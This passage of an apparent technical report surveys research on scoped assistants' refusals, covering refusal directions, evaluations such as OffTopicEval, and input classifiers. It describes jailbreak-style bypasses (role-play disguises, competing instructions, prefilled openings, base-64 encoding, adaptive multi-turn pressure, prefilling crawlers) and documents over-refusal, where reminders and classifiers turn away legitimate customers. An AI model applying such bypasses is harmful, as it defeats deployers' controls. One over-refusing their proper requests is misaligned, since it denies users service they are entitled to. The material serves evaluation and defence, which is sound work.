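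Two other results show that a deep change isn't always necessary. *ShallowDefend* (2026) deliberately concentrates the change near the start of the output, where the model writes an assessment of the request and then a decision that controls the rest of the reply. The trained model's predictions differ most from the untrained model's around the decision, then less as the reply continues. The paper argues that this keeps the benefit of acting early without relying on a fragile opening phrase. Yunis and colleagues found that a probe on a frozen model, which leaves the model's activations unchanged, resisted attacks well but refused too many legitimate requests.

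Some refusal training has a deeper effect. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer. The trained models' predictions differed from the base model's throughout the reasoning and the answer on safety questions, but barely differed on general questions.

### One refusal direction or several

Other researchers have looked for refusal in a model's activations, the numbers each layer produces. A direction is a pattern across these numbers that can be present more or less strongly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that, in each chat model it studied, one direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Suppressing that direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

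Later work found that a single direction is too simple an account of refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7–9 billion weights. These included responses to harmful requests, questions with missing information, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treated the model as a person. For each kind, they calculated a direction as the difference between the model's average activations on prompts it should decline and on prompts it should answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles.

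Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. Gemma refused 92–100% of harmful requests and 93–100% of harmless ones. The main difference was how it refused. One direction made Gemma remind the user that it was not human, and another made it briefly express confusion. Joad and colleagues conclude that the different kinds of refusal share a common core, with smaller features that determine the style.

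Suppressing the safety direction largely eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still declined about 30–50% of requests in the non-safety categories. On a mixed set of harmful requests, however, suppressing the same direction ended only 2–14% of refusals, which is also evidence against a single direction controlling all refusals.

None of the 11 kinds is a scope refusal, because a general model can write the script that the garden centre wants it to decline. If scope refusals use the same core, training on hundreds of them could make the model more likely to refuse in general. If they depend partly on separate features, tampering with the safety refusals might leave some scope refusals in place. Someone would have to test this on a scoped model.

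### Knowledge behind the refusal

When a model refuses to give information, that information can still be readable from its activations. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) describes linear probes that use a model's activations to predict the answers it would give if a jailbreak got past its refusal. The predictions were often accurate, even when the activations came from text unrelated to the refused subject. A probe's success shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The paper also compares the probes' predictions with the models' choices between pairs of items, and suggests that the information may influence the models' output.

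Recognising a harmful request and refusing it also seem to be separate processes. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in the model's activations, at different positions in the prompt. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this harmfulness signal gets clearer as a harmful reply goes on, if researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the activations there. A scoped model may likewise recognise that a request is off topic and answer it anyway, which is one reason to read its activations with a probe.

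Narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave very differently while leaving most of its internal processing the same. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) introduces a method for finding what such fine-tuning changes in a model's activations. Kassem and colleagues applied it to ten fine-tuned models, including some trained to believe false facts or to conceal a particular word. The changes were small and concentrated in a few features, often only one or two. Strengthening or weakening those features changed the trained behaviour, so the features helped to cause it.

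### Sentence form mistaken for subject

A model can also learn to recognise a domain by how people phrase questions about it. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues tested this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), using facts from Wikipedia. They chose 17 kinds of fact about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each kind its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, used "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They kept the wording neutral so that only the pattern indicated the domain.

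They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model OLMo 2 on 21,606 such examples, then asked the models to complete facts using either the usual pattern or one from another domain. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with each pattern, the usual one first.

| Test sentence | 1 billion weights | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording from training | 93 → 42 | 92 → 51 | 94 → 40 |
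| Synonyms | 91 → 40 | 91 → 43 | 93 → 42 |
| Antonyms | 90 → 41 | 90 → 49 | 93 → 56 |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24 → 25 | 22 → 27 | 13 → 24 |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 53 → 44 | 75 → 63 | 84 → 50 |

Using another domain's pattern roughly halved accuracy in the first row, even though the facts were the same. The largest model did no better than the smallest. Replacing words with their opposites barely affected accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same. But random words in the same pattern led to few correct answers, so the pattern wasn't enough by itself. Because the researchers controlled the training data, this is good evidence that fine-tuning can create the false link.

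The evidence on commercial models is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of short texts fell from 69% to 36% when the instruction used synonyms in a pattern from outside its apparent domain. But nobody outside OpenAI can confirm that GPT-4o trained on these patterns. Shaib and colleagues also counted a pattern as in-domain if the model had answered correctly with its original wording. Patterns that a model handles badly for any other reason would therefore count as outside the domain, which would exaggerate the drop.

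The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When researchers put an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises before each request, it refused only 2.5%. When they replaced the instruction's words with synonyms but kept its sentence pattern, it refused 35.7%. Familiar wording therefore seems to explain most of the drop, and sentence form very little.

The garden centre could easily create the same problem. Suppose its in-domain examples are nearly all questions, such as "How often should I water a fuchsia?", while its refusal examples are nearly all commands, such as "Write a Python script". The model could lower its training loss by refusing commands. It would then refuse "Write me a watering plan for my fuchsias" and answer "How do I sort a list in Python?" Both sets should contain questions, commands and fragments, and the test should include sentences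 like these two, because rewording an example without changing its grammar would not reveal the problem.

### Refusing one task and keeping a similar one

Refusal training can also affect tasks that the model should keep, possibly because of how the model was pretrained. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, studied this in two-layer networks that copied either the first or the last symbol of a short string. Four worked examples showed which task to do. Some networks saw both tasks equally often throughout pretraining, while others began with 90% of one task and gradually moved to an even mix. The researchers then trained each network to refuse one task and keep the other.

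The networks that started with an uneven mix learned to refuse the intended task and rarely refused the other. Those that started with an even mix also refused many examples of the task they should have kept, especially early in refusal training. To find out why, Bruijns and colleagues disabled the second layer's attention block before refusal training. In the even-mix networks, accuracy fell to 52% on one task and 43% on the other, so both tasks depended on that block. In the uneven-mix networks, accuracy fell to 2% on one task and stayed at 99% on the other.

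Refusal training reused the parts of the network that had performed the original tasks. When the researchers copied activations from a refused example into a run on the other task, the network refused that task too. The paper places refusal mainly in the "last two layers", which appear to be the attention and feed-forward blocks of the network's second layer. This is little evidence of where refusals would be in a model with dozens of layers.

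These interventions show what caused the refusals in the toy networks, but the general link between shared circuits and over-refusal is only a correlation. Across many training settings, networks with more specialised parts over-refused less, with a correlation of −0.70 in two-layer networks and −0.21 in four-layer ones. Specialisation accounts for about half of the variation in over-refusal in the two-layer networks but only 4% in the four-layer ones. The correlation weakened so much with two extra layers that this is a reason not to rely on the result for a commercial model. The comparison of the two mixes was also uneven, because only 22 of the 100 even-mix networks learned both tasks well enough for the researchers to include them.

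Training a garden centre's model to refuse questions just outside its domain, such as how to sue over a hedge, can also make it refuse proper ones, such as how to prune a hedge. This may be partly because the model uses some of the same processing for both.

Bruijns and colleagues also trained four-layer networks on an artificial language with rules, such as that anyone called Bob must be a builder. For one group of networks, they mixed in rule-breaking sentences at a steady rate. For the other, they added them rarely at first and more often later. They then fine-tuned both groups on correct sentences only. Afterward, both groups wrote almost no rule-breaking sentences of their own, but when a prompt directly triggered a rule, the networks trained on the steady mix were more likely to break it. A deployer who reads only typical conversations could miss this kind of difference.

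## Testing refusals with plain questions, role-play and pressure

The garden centre's assistant should refuse to write a Python script and should answer a question about curling tomato leaves. Before putting the assistant on its website, the garden centre needs to measure how often it does each. The tests should also include customers who insist, tell a story or hide the request in a gardening task.

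### Scores and base rates

*OffTopicEval* combines acceptance and refusal into one number, the operational safety score. Write A for the percentage of in-domain requests that a model answers. Write R for the average of two refusal rates, one for plain off-topic requests and one for disguised requests, which are off-topic requests wrapped in a story or task that makes them look as if they belong to the domain. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R:

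S = 2 · A · R / (A + R)

Llama 3.3 70B answered 99.62% of in-domain requests (A). It refused 69.73% of plain off-topic requests but only 4.21% of disguised ones, for an average refusal rate (R) of 36.97%. The score S is the harmonic mean of A and R, 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.9. An ordinary average would be 68.3. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower rate, and a model that answers everything or refuses everything scores 0.

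The score gives off-topic and in-domain requests equal weight, but a shop's customers mostly ask about the shop. Suppose the garden centre receives 10,000 requests and 3% of them are off topic. The assistant answers 95% of the in-domain requests and refuses 98% of the off-topic ones.

| Requests | Number | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the domain | 9,700 | 9,215 | 485 |
| Off topic | 300 | 6 | 294 |

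The score would be an excellent 96.5, yet 485 of the 779 refusals (62%) would go to customers with a proper question. If q is the share of requests that are off topic, and A and R are fractions, the share of refusals that are correct is

q · R / (q · R + (1 − q) · (1 − A))

With q at 3%, the assistant would have to answer about 99.7% of in-domain questions before nine in ten of its refusals were correct. A test with 100 in-domain questions can't confirm a rate that high. Even if the assistant answers all 100, its true rate of wrongful refusal could be as high as about 3% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean refusing 291 of 9,700 customers wrongly. After launch, the garden centre can measure the share of refusals that are wrong directly by reading a random sample of refused messages.

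### Plain questions and disguised ones

*OffTopicEval* tested each model with 21 system prompts in turn, for assistants such as a bank helper, a hotel-booking bot and a medical scheduler. It did not fine-tune the models, so the main results show how well a system prompt, rather than refusal training, keeps a general model in its domain.

The plain off-topic questions were 3,351 short multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a common test for language models covering subjects from anatomy to US foreign policy. Llama 3.3 70B rewrote every question for every assistant as a detailed role-play in which picking the right answer looks like part of the assistant's job. In a garden-centre version, a physics question might appear as a choice that staff must make on a stock form. This produced 70,371 disguised requests in English.

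ChatGPT wrote 50 in-domain questions for each assistant, and the final set includes only those that all three annotators placed in the domain. The set therefore has few borderline questions, so the assistants would probably refuse real customers more often than they did in the test. The table gives percentages for English, with the combined score in the last column.

| Model | In-domain answered | Plain refused | Disguised refused | Score |
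|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Mistral 24B (open) | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-3 235B (open) | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B (open) | 99.3 | 80.4 | 35.8 | 73.3 |
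| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 73.7 | 94.2 | 18.2 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku, every model in the table refused at least two-thirds of the plain questions. Among the open models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma failed to refuse an average of 12% of the plain questions and 83% of the disguised ones. (The paper's introduction gives about 71% for the disguised ones, but its table shows that this is the increase in percentage points.) Mistral and GPT-4o mini refused many more disguised requests, but they also refused more than a quarter of the proper questions.

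Claude 3.5 Haiku does the reverse, refusing disguised requests far more often than plain ones. This may be because the disguises include pressure not to refuse, which makes them look like manipulation. If so, a high refusal rate on disguised requests doesn't prove that a model has recognised the subject.

Disguising the questions also made the answers less accurate. Five open models answered 81–85% of the original exam questions correctly, but only 67–71% of the versions rewritten for the bank helper. Someone seeking free coding help might therefore get it, but with more mistakes. The researchers also got two high-scoring models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to answer a coding question outside the assistant's domain by using a further rewriting, whose details they withheld.

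### Why the scores vary

Some Qwen-3 models can write out their reasoning before they reply. The paper suggests that this makes them easier to fool, because they may reason their way into accepting a disguised request. With reasoning, the combined score fell for five of the seven sizes tested both ways, for example from 71.6 to 34.2 for the 32B model. But it rose from 65.1 to 88.6 for the 30B model and from 50.9 to 78.7 for the 4B model. For those two sizes, the researchers used separately released reasoning and non-reasoning models, while for the others they appear to have used one model in two modes. How a model learned to reason may therefore affect its score more than whether it reasons.

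Results in one language don't carry over to another. Most models refused more disguised requests in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Qwen-3 235B refused 29% in English, 40% in Chinese and 62% in Hindi, perhaps because translation weakened the disguise. However, Mistral answered 73% of on-topic questions in English but only 49% in Hindi, and Gemma 3 27B refused 94% of plain off-topic questions in English but only 50% in Chinese. The published Chinese and Hindi scores for Gemma and Phi don't match what you get from their acceptance and refusal rates, so the rates are safer to use.

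The content of the system prompt also affects how often a model refuses. The researchers divided each prompt into eight sections and added them one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of plain questions with the first section alone, 33% with four, 73% with five and 85% with six, but only 71% with all eight. In the published prompts, the fifth section tells the assistant how to resist manipulation and the sixth gives it a fixed refusal sentence. The garden centre should include both, though Mistral's acceptance of proper questions dropped from 88% to 78% when the researchers added those two sections.

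In an appendix, the researchers report fine-tuning LoRA adapters for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen-3 4B on 2,000 examples, half of them refusals, from ten assistants. Gemma's score fell from 63.8 to 58.2 and Qwen's from 50.9 to 8.9. After training, Qwen refused only 3% of plain off-topic questions. Yunis and colleagues had much better results with SFT, but each of their models had one fixed set of tasks to accept, while these adapters had to serve many different assistants. Even so, the garden centre should run the same test before and after training to check whether training has made refusals rarer.

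### What happens after one success

The researchers then tested whether the model is less likely to refuse an off-topic question after it has answered a disguised one. They opened a conversation with a disguised request that the model was known to answer, then asked another off-topic question. The table shows the percentage of these follow-up questions that the model refused, compared with its refusal rate in a fresh conversation.

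| Model | Plain questions refused | Disguised requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 → 53.0 | 68.9 → 2.8 |
| Phi-4 15B | 87.6 → 58.7 | 66.7 → 8.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 99.9 → 80.6 | 94.9 → 69.5 |
| Mistral 24B | 99.9 → 99.3 | 92.9 → 29.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.7 → 99.1 | 74.2 → 23.3 |

Once a conversation contained an off-topic answer from the model, all five models refused far fewer disguised requests. Refusals of plain questions fell sharply for Llama, Phi-4 and Qwen-3, barely changed for Mistral and rose slightly for Gemma. A likely cause is that the model's own off-topic answer is now part of the text it continues from. The experiment used only one assistant, for human resources questions, and it was unusual in that Llama refused 69% of disguised requests there, compared with 4% across all 21 assistants. If the garden centre finds one off-topic answer in its logs, it should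 read the rest of that conversation.

### Reminder prompts and their cost

*OffTopicEval* also tests two reminders that the software adds after the user's message. The first, described earlier, points the model back to its system prompt. The second has the model restate the request in its shortest form, which removes the story. The table gives the percentage of in-domain questions answered, then the percentage of disguised requests refused.

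| Model | No reminder | Restate the request | Return to the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6 / 4.2 | 91.4 / 37.1 | 98.3 / 85.4 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 / 24.0 | 88.6 / 73.3 | 86.2 / 96.8 |
| Phi-4 15B | 95.1 / 27.8 | 90.8 / 75.1 | 84.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.7 / 18.2 | 92.7 / 19.5 | 37.1 / 69.3 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 / 63.4 | 98.4 / 74.5 | 98.2 / 73.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 / 37.3 | 81.9 / 70.6 | 56.6 / 93.8 |

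The system-prompt reminder worked well for Llama, raising its combined score to 95.0, but it made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse far too many proper questions. For the garden centre's 10,000 requests, assuming all 300 off-topic ones were plain questions, the reminder would stop about three more off-topic requests and turn away nearly 3,900 more customers with proper questions. Results also varied by language. With the same reminder, Mistral answered only 30% of proper questions in Chinese and 19% in Hindi.

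Both reminders, as published, also make the model state whether it will answer before answering. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the reminder from the effect of making an explicit decision.

According to its title, *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found a general pattern in safety instructions that may explain such costs. Response bias is a model's readiness to refuse anything at all, and discriminability is how well it tells the two kinds of request apart. A standard measure of discriminability is

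d′ = z(refusal rate on off-topic requests) − z(refusal rate on proper requests)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For disguised requests, the system-prompt reminder raised d′ for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only from 1.5 to 1.7, so the model was mostly just readier to refuse. For Llama, d′ rose from 0.9 to 3.2, a real improvement in telling requests apart. The garden centre can calculate the same figure from its own two test sets before it decides to keep a reminder.

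### Newer models and mixed requests

The models in OffTopicEval date from 2025 or earlier. Tests suggest that 2026 models follow a single company rule well but struggle when one message contains both a permitted request and a forbidden one, as in "My neighbour's tree roots cracked my wall. How do I stop them, and how much does he owe me?" The assistant should answer the first question and decline the second.

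For *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated 900 such requests for 30 invented companies. They put each company's rules in the system prompt and paired each request with a list of what the reply must include and leave out. Five models made errors in 2–4% of cases when given the same rules one at a time, and in 16–49% of cases when one request involved several rules.

GPT-5.5 made errors on 13% of the requests that mixed permitted and forbidden content, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 14%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 21% and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 46%. Some wrong replies gave forbidden content, and others withheld what the customer was entitled to. Liu and colleagues also tried 30 requests on each of three real city chatbots, in Tampa, Denver and Seabrook, and judged 44 of the 90 replies wrong.

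These rates depend on how the researchers chose the requests. Two test models failed only 4% of the time when a model wrote the requests from the raw rules, but 32% of the time under the full method, which looks for combinations likely to cause trouble. However, the automatic judge missed 30% of the errors that people found. Nearly half of 1,000 real chatbot exchanges involved more than one rule, and those were about three times as likely to go wrong. The garden centre should therefore join some of its near misses to ordinary plant questions and score each half of the reply separately.

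Deliberate attempts to get round a company's rules are even harder for models to refuse. *COMPASS* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 5,920 requests in eight industries. The models handled over 95% of legitimate requests but refused only 13–40% of the forbidden ones the researchers wrote to get past the rules.

More capable models aren't reliably better at staying within scope. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested eight models as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The models kept within the limits of their assignment in 34–87% of runs, and the most capable ones varied widely. Those limits concern which actions an agent may take, not which subjects it may discuss, so the result is only indirect evidence about scope refusals.

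### Attacks on fine-tuned models

All of these tests used prompted models, except the two in OffTopicEval's appendix. Yunis and colleagues scoped Mistral 7B with each of their methods and attacked the resulting versions. They assumed the attacker could edit only the user's message, like a visitor to the garden centre's website.

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Competing instructions | Adds a second set of standing instructions that permits an off-topic task |
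| Worked example | Shows the model an off-topic request with its answer, then asks a new one |
| Earlier turn | Starts with a permitted request and its answer, then goes off topic |
| Suggested opening | Ends the message with the first words of a willing reply |
| Encoding | Writes the request in base-64, a code made of letters, digits and a few symbols |
| Automated rewriting | Has another model rewrite the request, see which versions succeed and revise those |

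The researchers also combined an earlier turn with competing instructions. The system prompt alone and SFT did poorly. DPO did better but still had many failures. Circuit breakers, alone or after SFT, gave the best balance between blocking attacks and letting proper requests through. The probe also blocked many attacks, but it refused many proper requests, and an earlier turn made it less effective against kinds of off-topic request missing from its training. They conclude that no method was "even close to perfect".

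This ranking differs from the one for ordinary requests, where SFT was the sensible default because it gave the best answers. SFT mainly changes the start of a reply, which probably makes its refusals easier to bypass. The garden centre can accept that if it would lose only the cost of a few scripts.

The automated rewriting is the weakest part of the evidence. It was so resource-intensive that the researchers tried only ten requests per dataset, so each success raises the success rate by ten percentage points. The rewriting model was a Mistral 7B, and attackers now have far better models.

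The models didn't refuse the encoded requests, but most of their replies were invalid code or stock phrases such as "Hello world!", which are useless to an attacker. Counting only refusals therefore made every method seem to fail on these requests. A tester should record whether the model refuses, answers or does neither. Otherwise, the garden centre would count a nonsense reply as a leaked script.

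### Insistence and long conversations

A customer who gets a refusal may try again. In *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*, Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models followed company rules in the system prompt when faced with single requests, friendly conversations and determined pressure. The 1,100 rules came from 30 industries and included one that stops a school's assistant from editing students' essays. The table gives the percentage of rules that each model clearly broke.

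| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| After 2–4 permitted requests | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 7.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Under adaptive pressure | 25.1 | 37.6 | 38.0 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 84.4 |

A few friendly messages made no difference for most models, but adaptive attacks did get models to break the rules. In these attacks, one model planned a strategy, another wrote the messages and revised them after each reply, and a judge stopped the conversation once the target broke the rule. Role-play, storytelling and requests for imitation documents were among the most effective strategies against GPT-4o. They make the forbidden content look like a normal part of the company's work, much as OffTopicEval's disguises do.

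The attacker had five strategies per rule and up to seven turns for each, and one success was enough. If the attempts were independent, an overall success rate of 25% would mean that each strategy worked only about 6% of the time, and a rate of 84% would mean 31%. The per-strategy rate is more relevant to a customer who tries once, and the overall rate to someone who wants free coding help every day and keeps trying until something works. The judge agreed only moderately with human raters, so small differences between models mean little.

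The effect of pressure may depend on how the model first responds to it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) applied pressure over two turns. When a DeepSeek model had resisted a manager's spoken pressure in the first turn, it withstood a manager's order in the second 95% of the time, compared with 25% when the first turn had no pressure. After a neutral question, a Kimi model corrected itself in 62% of cases where it had broken a rule unprompted, but in only 20% of cases where cost pressure from an employee had caused the violation. The paper attributes this to commitment, a model's tendency to stick to the position it has taken. Selection could also explain some of it, because the cases where a model resists strong pressure may be ones where it would have held firm anyway.

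Long conversations are a separate problem, and the evidence on them is mixed. In the study of distractors described earlier, Nvidia's untrained model followed them far more often late in a conversation than at the start. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), models under pressure followed their instructions less closely within six turns. Those conversations filled at most 6.3% of the text the models could take in, so forgetting can't be the reason. The models may have given more weight to the latest message.

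Refusals don't always weaken steadily as a conversation gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) argues that the gradual drift away from earlier context stays within limits instead of growing with every turn. In *OffTopicEval*, asking several ordinary banking questions before an off-topic one lowered most models' refusal rates only slightly, and Qwen-3's hardly at all. The customer's behaviour seems to matter more than the length of the conversation, so the garden centre should test a long, friendly chat about roses and a short, insistent one separately.

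### Does a harmless answer show lost control?

*OffTopicEval* argues that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control". In this view, a garden-centre assistant that solves a physics problem is more likely to do something that costs the company money or hurts someone.

Some evidence supports this. One successful disguise made further off-topic answers more likely in the same conversation. Role-play is also effective against both company rules and safety training. And if the garden centre relies on its system prompt to stop the assistant from recommending doses of digoxin, the prompt's failure to keep out physics questions is worrying.

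Models are trained separately to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that rarely refuses off-topic questions can still refuse dangerous ones, at least when nobody is attacking it. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused only 8% of the plain off-topic questions, but *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that it refused requests about weapons, human trafficking and self-harm.

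Varshney and colleagues give similar evidence. When they left the company's rules out of the system prompt, models broke between 38% and 65% of those rules, counting borderline cases, but a safety classifier flagged at most 0.4% of the replies as unsafe. Joad and colleagues found separate directions for different kinds of refusal, which also fits this evidence. Subject matter doesn't explain the difference, because each kind of refusal included prompts on many subjects.

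OffTopicEval gives an example of a costly failure that better scope refusals would not have prevented. A tribunal made Air Canada honour what its chatbot had told a customer about the airline's fares, a subject well within an airline's domain.

A harmless off-topic answer is therefore good evidence that the system prompt is failing, but weak evidence about dangers covered by the developer's safety training. To test whether going off topic makes the assistant less likely to refuse harmful requests, the garden centre could get it to write a Python script, follow this with a request from its harmful test set, and compare the refusal rate with that in a fresh conversation. If the rates are the same, the script wasted tokens but did not weaken those refusals.

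### Mapping what a model refuses

In the tests described so far, the tester chose the questions. An outsider who doesn't know a model's rules, such as a journalist or a customer's lawyer, may want to find out what it refuses without guessing every topic in advance. Rager and colleagues built a program for this that works like a web crawler, which finds new pages by following links from pages it has already visited.

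1. The program asks the model about a sensitive topic and supplies the start of the reply, so that the model continues a list of topics it must avoid. This technique is called prefilling.
2. It takes the first ten topics and removes any that are too similar to ones it already has.
3. For each new topic, the model writes six requests, and the program then sends them to it. If the model refuses at least half, the topic counts as refused.
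4. The program picks a refused topic at random and starts again from there.

Another language model then groups the results. The requests in step 3 need to vary because, when the researchers used only simple templates such as "What do you think of [topic]?", they missed refusals that depended on how a person asked rather than on the subject.

The researchers checked the crawler on Tulu 3 8B, whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. The crawler found 30 of them according to the paper's table, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 and took fewer prompts. The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it found refusals on subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Taiwan and protests, that direct questions had missed.

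It also found this censorship in a version of DeepSeek's model that Perplexity had retrained to remove it, though Perplexity's own tests had found none. When compressed to 8-bit numbers, which makes a model cheaper to run, the retrained model still refused ten groups of topics that the full version answered. Perplexity's public service was running the compressed version until the company fixed the problem in April 2025. The garden centre should test the exact version it puts online, after any compression.

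The method relies on prefilling the model's reply, which most commercial services and the chat window on a shop's website don't allow. The crawler also can't show whether a refusal was intended or was a side effect of training. An outsider may even mistake a filter's block for a refusal by the model. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), which compares models' stated refusal rules with their behavior, includes a request that Microsoft's Azure filter blocked before the model could reply.

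For a scoped model, the search would have to run the other way, starting with subjects the assistant should answer, because a list of everything the garden centre's assistant refuses would be endless. The program would move outwards from roses to hedges to the law on hedges, sending several requests at each step and recording where the answers stop. If they stop at hedges, the assistant is turning away customers. If they continue past the law on hedges to divorce law, its scope is too loose.

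## Checks placed around the model

Every method of training refusals lets some off-topic requests through, so a deployer may want to add checks that don't depend on the model refusing. The garden centre could check the customer's message before the model reads it, the model's activations while it reads, the finished reply, or any action the assistant takes in the shop's systems, such as cancelling an order. The shop can change most of these checks without retraining the assistant.

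### Comparing the request with the system prompt

An input classifier is a small model that estimates the probability that a message is off topic. Singapore's Government Technology Agency wanted a single classifier that would work for many assistants. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes the resulting classifier, which takes both the assistant's system prompt and the user's message as input and is trained to judge whether the message fits the prompt. If the garden centre starts selling fish ponds, it only has to edit its assistant's system prompt.

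The agency had no real messages before launch, so the researchers used GPT-4o to generate training data. They described what counts as off topic, including awkward cases such as very short messages, and GPT-4o wrote more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a message, half of them on topic. The researchers tried a cross-encoder, which reads the prompt and message as one text, and a bi-encoder, which turns each into a separate embedding and then compares the two. The bi-encoder suits long system prompts.

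The table shows results on 17,201 generated pairs kept out of training. Recall is the share of off-topic messages that a method flags, and precision is the share of flagged messages that are off topic.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests | 94% | 97% |
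| Closest match among six labelled examples | 94% | 63% |
| Cosine similarity of the two embeddings | 97% | 42% |

Both trained classifiers take about 0.03 seconds per message on an inexpensive graphics card. Plain cosine similarity misses more than half of the off-topic messages, but some assistants rely on a version of it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant that compares the question with the passages it retrieved and rejects the question if the average similarity is below 0.3. It then compares the reply with the same passages, using a threshold of 0.5. At the garden centre, the question about damages for a cracked wall would probably pass the first test, because the shop has pages about tree roots.

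Half of the messages in the Singapore test were off topic, compared with 300 of the garden centre's 10,000 requests. At the same error rates, the cross-encoder would wrongly block 97 of the garden centre's on-topic requests, a quarter of all its refusals. The garden centre can change this number by adjusting the probability at which the classifier blocks a message. The agency has used the classifier internally since September 2024 and typically sets this threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

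Chua and colleagues also paired harmful requests from other datasets with randomly chosen system prompts. On one set, the bi-encoder flagged 99% of the requests and the cross-encoder flagged 83%. On a set of harmful prompts specific to Singapore, they flagged 86% and 74%. The cross-encoder scored higher on the generated test but lower on all four outside tests, so a deployer shouldn't choose a classifier by its score on generated data.

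### Testing a classifier on real customers

A more recent classifier from the bank JPMorgan Chase shows how much harder real messages can be to classify. Lakara, Shi and Silavong (*Fence*, 2026) built it for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. They had 250 real on-topic queries and needed equally realistic off-topic ones, which one language model wrote. A second model saw a real query and a generated one, guessed which was which and explained why. A third used the explanations to improve the first model's instructions, and the cycle repeated. The researchers kept the second model's instructions fixed because, when they let those change too, it drifted into judging whether queries were harmful.

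They used the data to train a LoRA adapter for Gemma 3 1B, then tested it on 200 real queries that people had labelled, 46 of them off topic. The classifier was right 76% of the time, slightly less than the 77% it would have scored by calling every query on topic. Gemma without the adapter also scored 77%, apparently by calling almost every query on topic.

A fairer measure is macro F1, which averages the harmonic mean of precision and recall across the two classes. Calling every query on topic scores 0.44. The trained classifier, the best method tested, scored 0.66. GPT-5.2 scored 0.45 with a prompt written by another language model, though a carefully written prompt might do better. The trained classifier's two scores together imply that it caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic queries and wrongly blocked about 24 of the 154 on-topic ones.

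Forty-six queries is a small sample, and the bank's chatbot has little in common with the Singapore test, so the drop from 0.99 to 0.66 doesn't measure the effect of real data precisely. But it is in the same direction as the gap between synthetic and human distractors in the Nvidia study. The garden centre should label a few hundred real messages before it trusts any score.

Better training data may narrow the gap. *BARRED* (2026) has several models debate the label of each borderline example, and reports that 3-billion-parameter classifiers trained on the resulting data match or beat much larger models on four kinds of custom policy. A classifier probably doesn't need to write out its reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that reasoning changed a safety classifier's first verdict on only about 5% of inputs, at roughly 100 times the cost.

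### Reading the activations

A probe uses the assistant's own model to sort requests. The probe that Yunis and colleagues built works as follows:

1. The frozen general model processes the system prompt and the request, but doesn't write a reply.
2. At each layer, the software averages the activations over all tokens except the first, whose values are unusually large.
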